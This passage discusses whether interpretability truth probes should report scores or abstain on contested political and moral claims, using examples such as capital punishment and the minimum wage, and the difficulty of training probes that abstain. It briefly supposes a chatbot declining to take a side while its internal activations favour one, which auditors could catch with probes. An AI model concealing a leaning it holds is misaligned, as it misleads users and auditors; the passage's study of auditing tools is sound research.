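If a probe gives "Capital punishment is unjust" a score of 0.9, the case for reporting that score is strongest when someone is auditing the model. A chatbot may decline to take a side while its activations favour one, and an auditor would miss this if the probe abstained. When the dispute is about evidence, the score can also be useful as an estimate of whether the claim is true. A score of 0.7 for a claim about the minimum wage, for example, could be a reasonable credence, if the probe measures credence at all.

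The case for abstaining is strongest when software acts on the score. Bao and colleagues used a truth probe to filter a model's answers to trivia questions. A similar filter for moral claims would remove one side of each argument, and the model's instructions could determine which side. Labelling a value judgement "true" would also give it an authority that training on statements about cities and films can't justify.

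Abstaining on every claim that divides political parties would leave falsehoods about climate change unflagged. A person has to decide which disputes are still open, because a probe's score doesn't show whether people disagree for good reasons.

Neither policy is right for all three kinds of dispute. For the hot dog, abstaining until someone supplies a definition has little downside. For capital punishment, a range of scores would be more informative than a single one. If a default score of 0.7 becomes 0.95 under a liberal instruction and 0.1 under a conservative one, the range shows both the model's default leaning and how easily an instruction overrides it. For the minimum wage, it would be most useful to add how far the score moves when the prompt contains a new study, compared with an irrelevant passage of the same length.

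The direct evidence is too limited to show whether such a scheme would work. Kozlowski and colleagues' test covers only American politics and doesn't distinguish between disputes about evidence, values and meaning. Its median scores for each side also don't show whether the scores for two opposing claims add up to about 1, as credences should.

Building a probe that abstains is difficult too. Conformal prediction with two classes typically abstains on claims near the boundary, and a contested statement with a score of 0.86 may be far from it. A three-class probe could learn from examples labelled "disputed", but those examples would be full of words like "abortion" and "guns", just as the invented-entity datasets are full of strange names. "Abortion is legal in France" would be a good test because it is a settled fact on a disputed subject. A probe that had only learned to recognise the subject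 would abstain on it.
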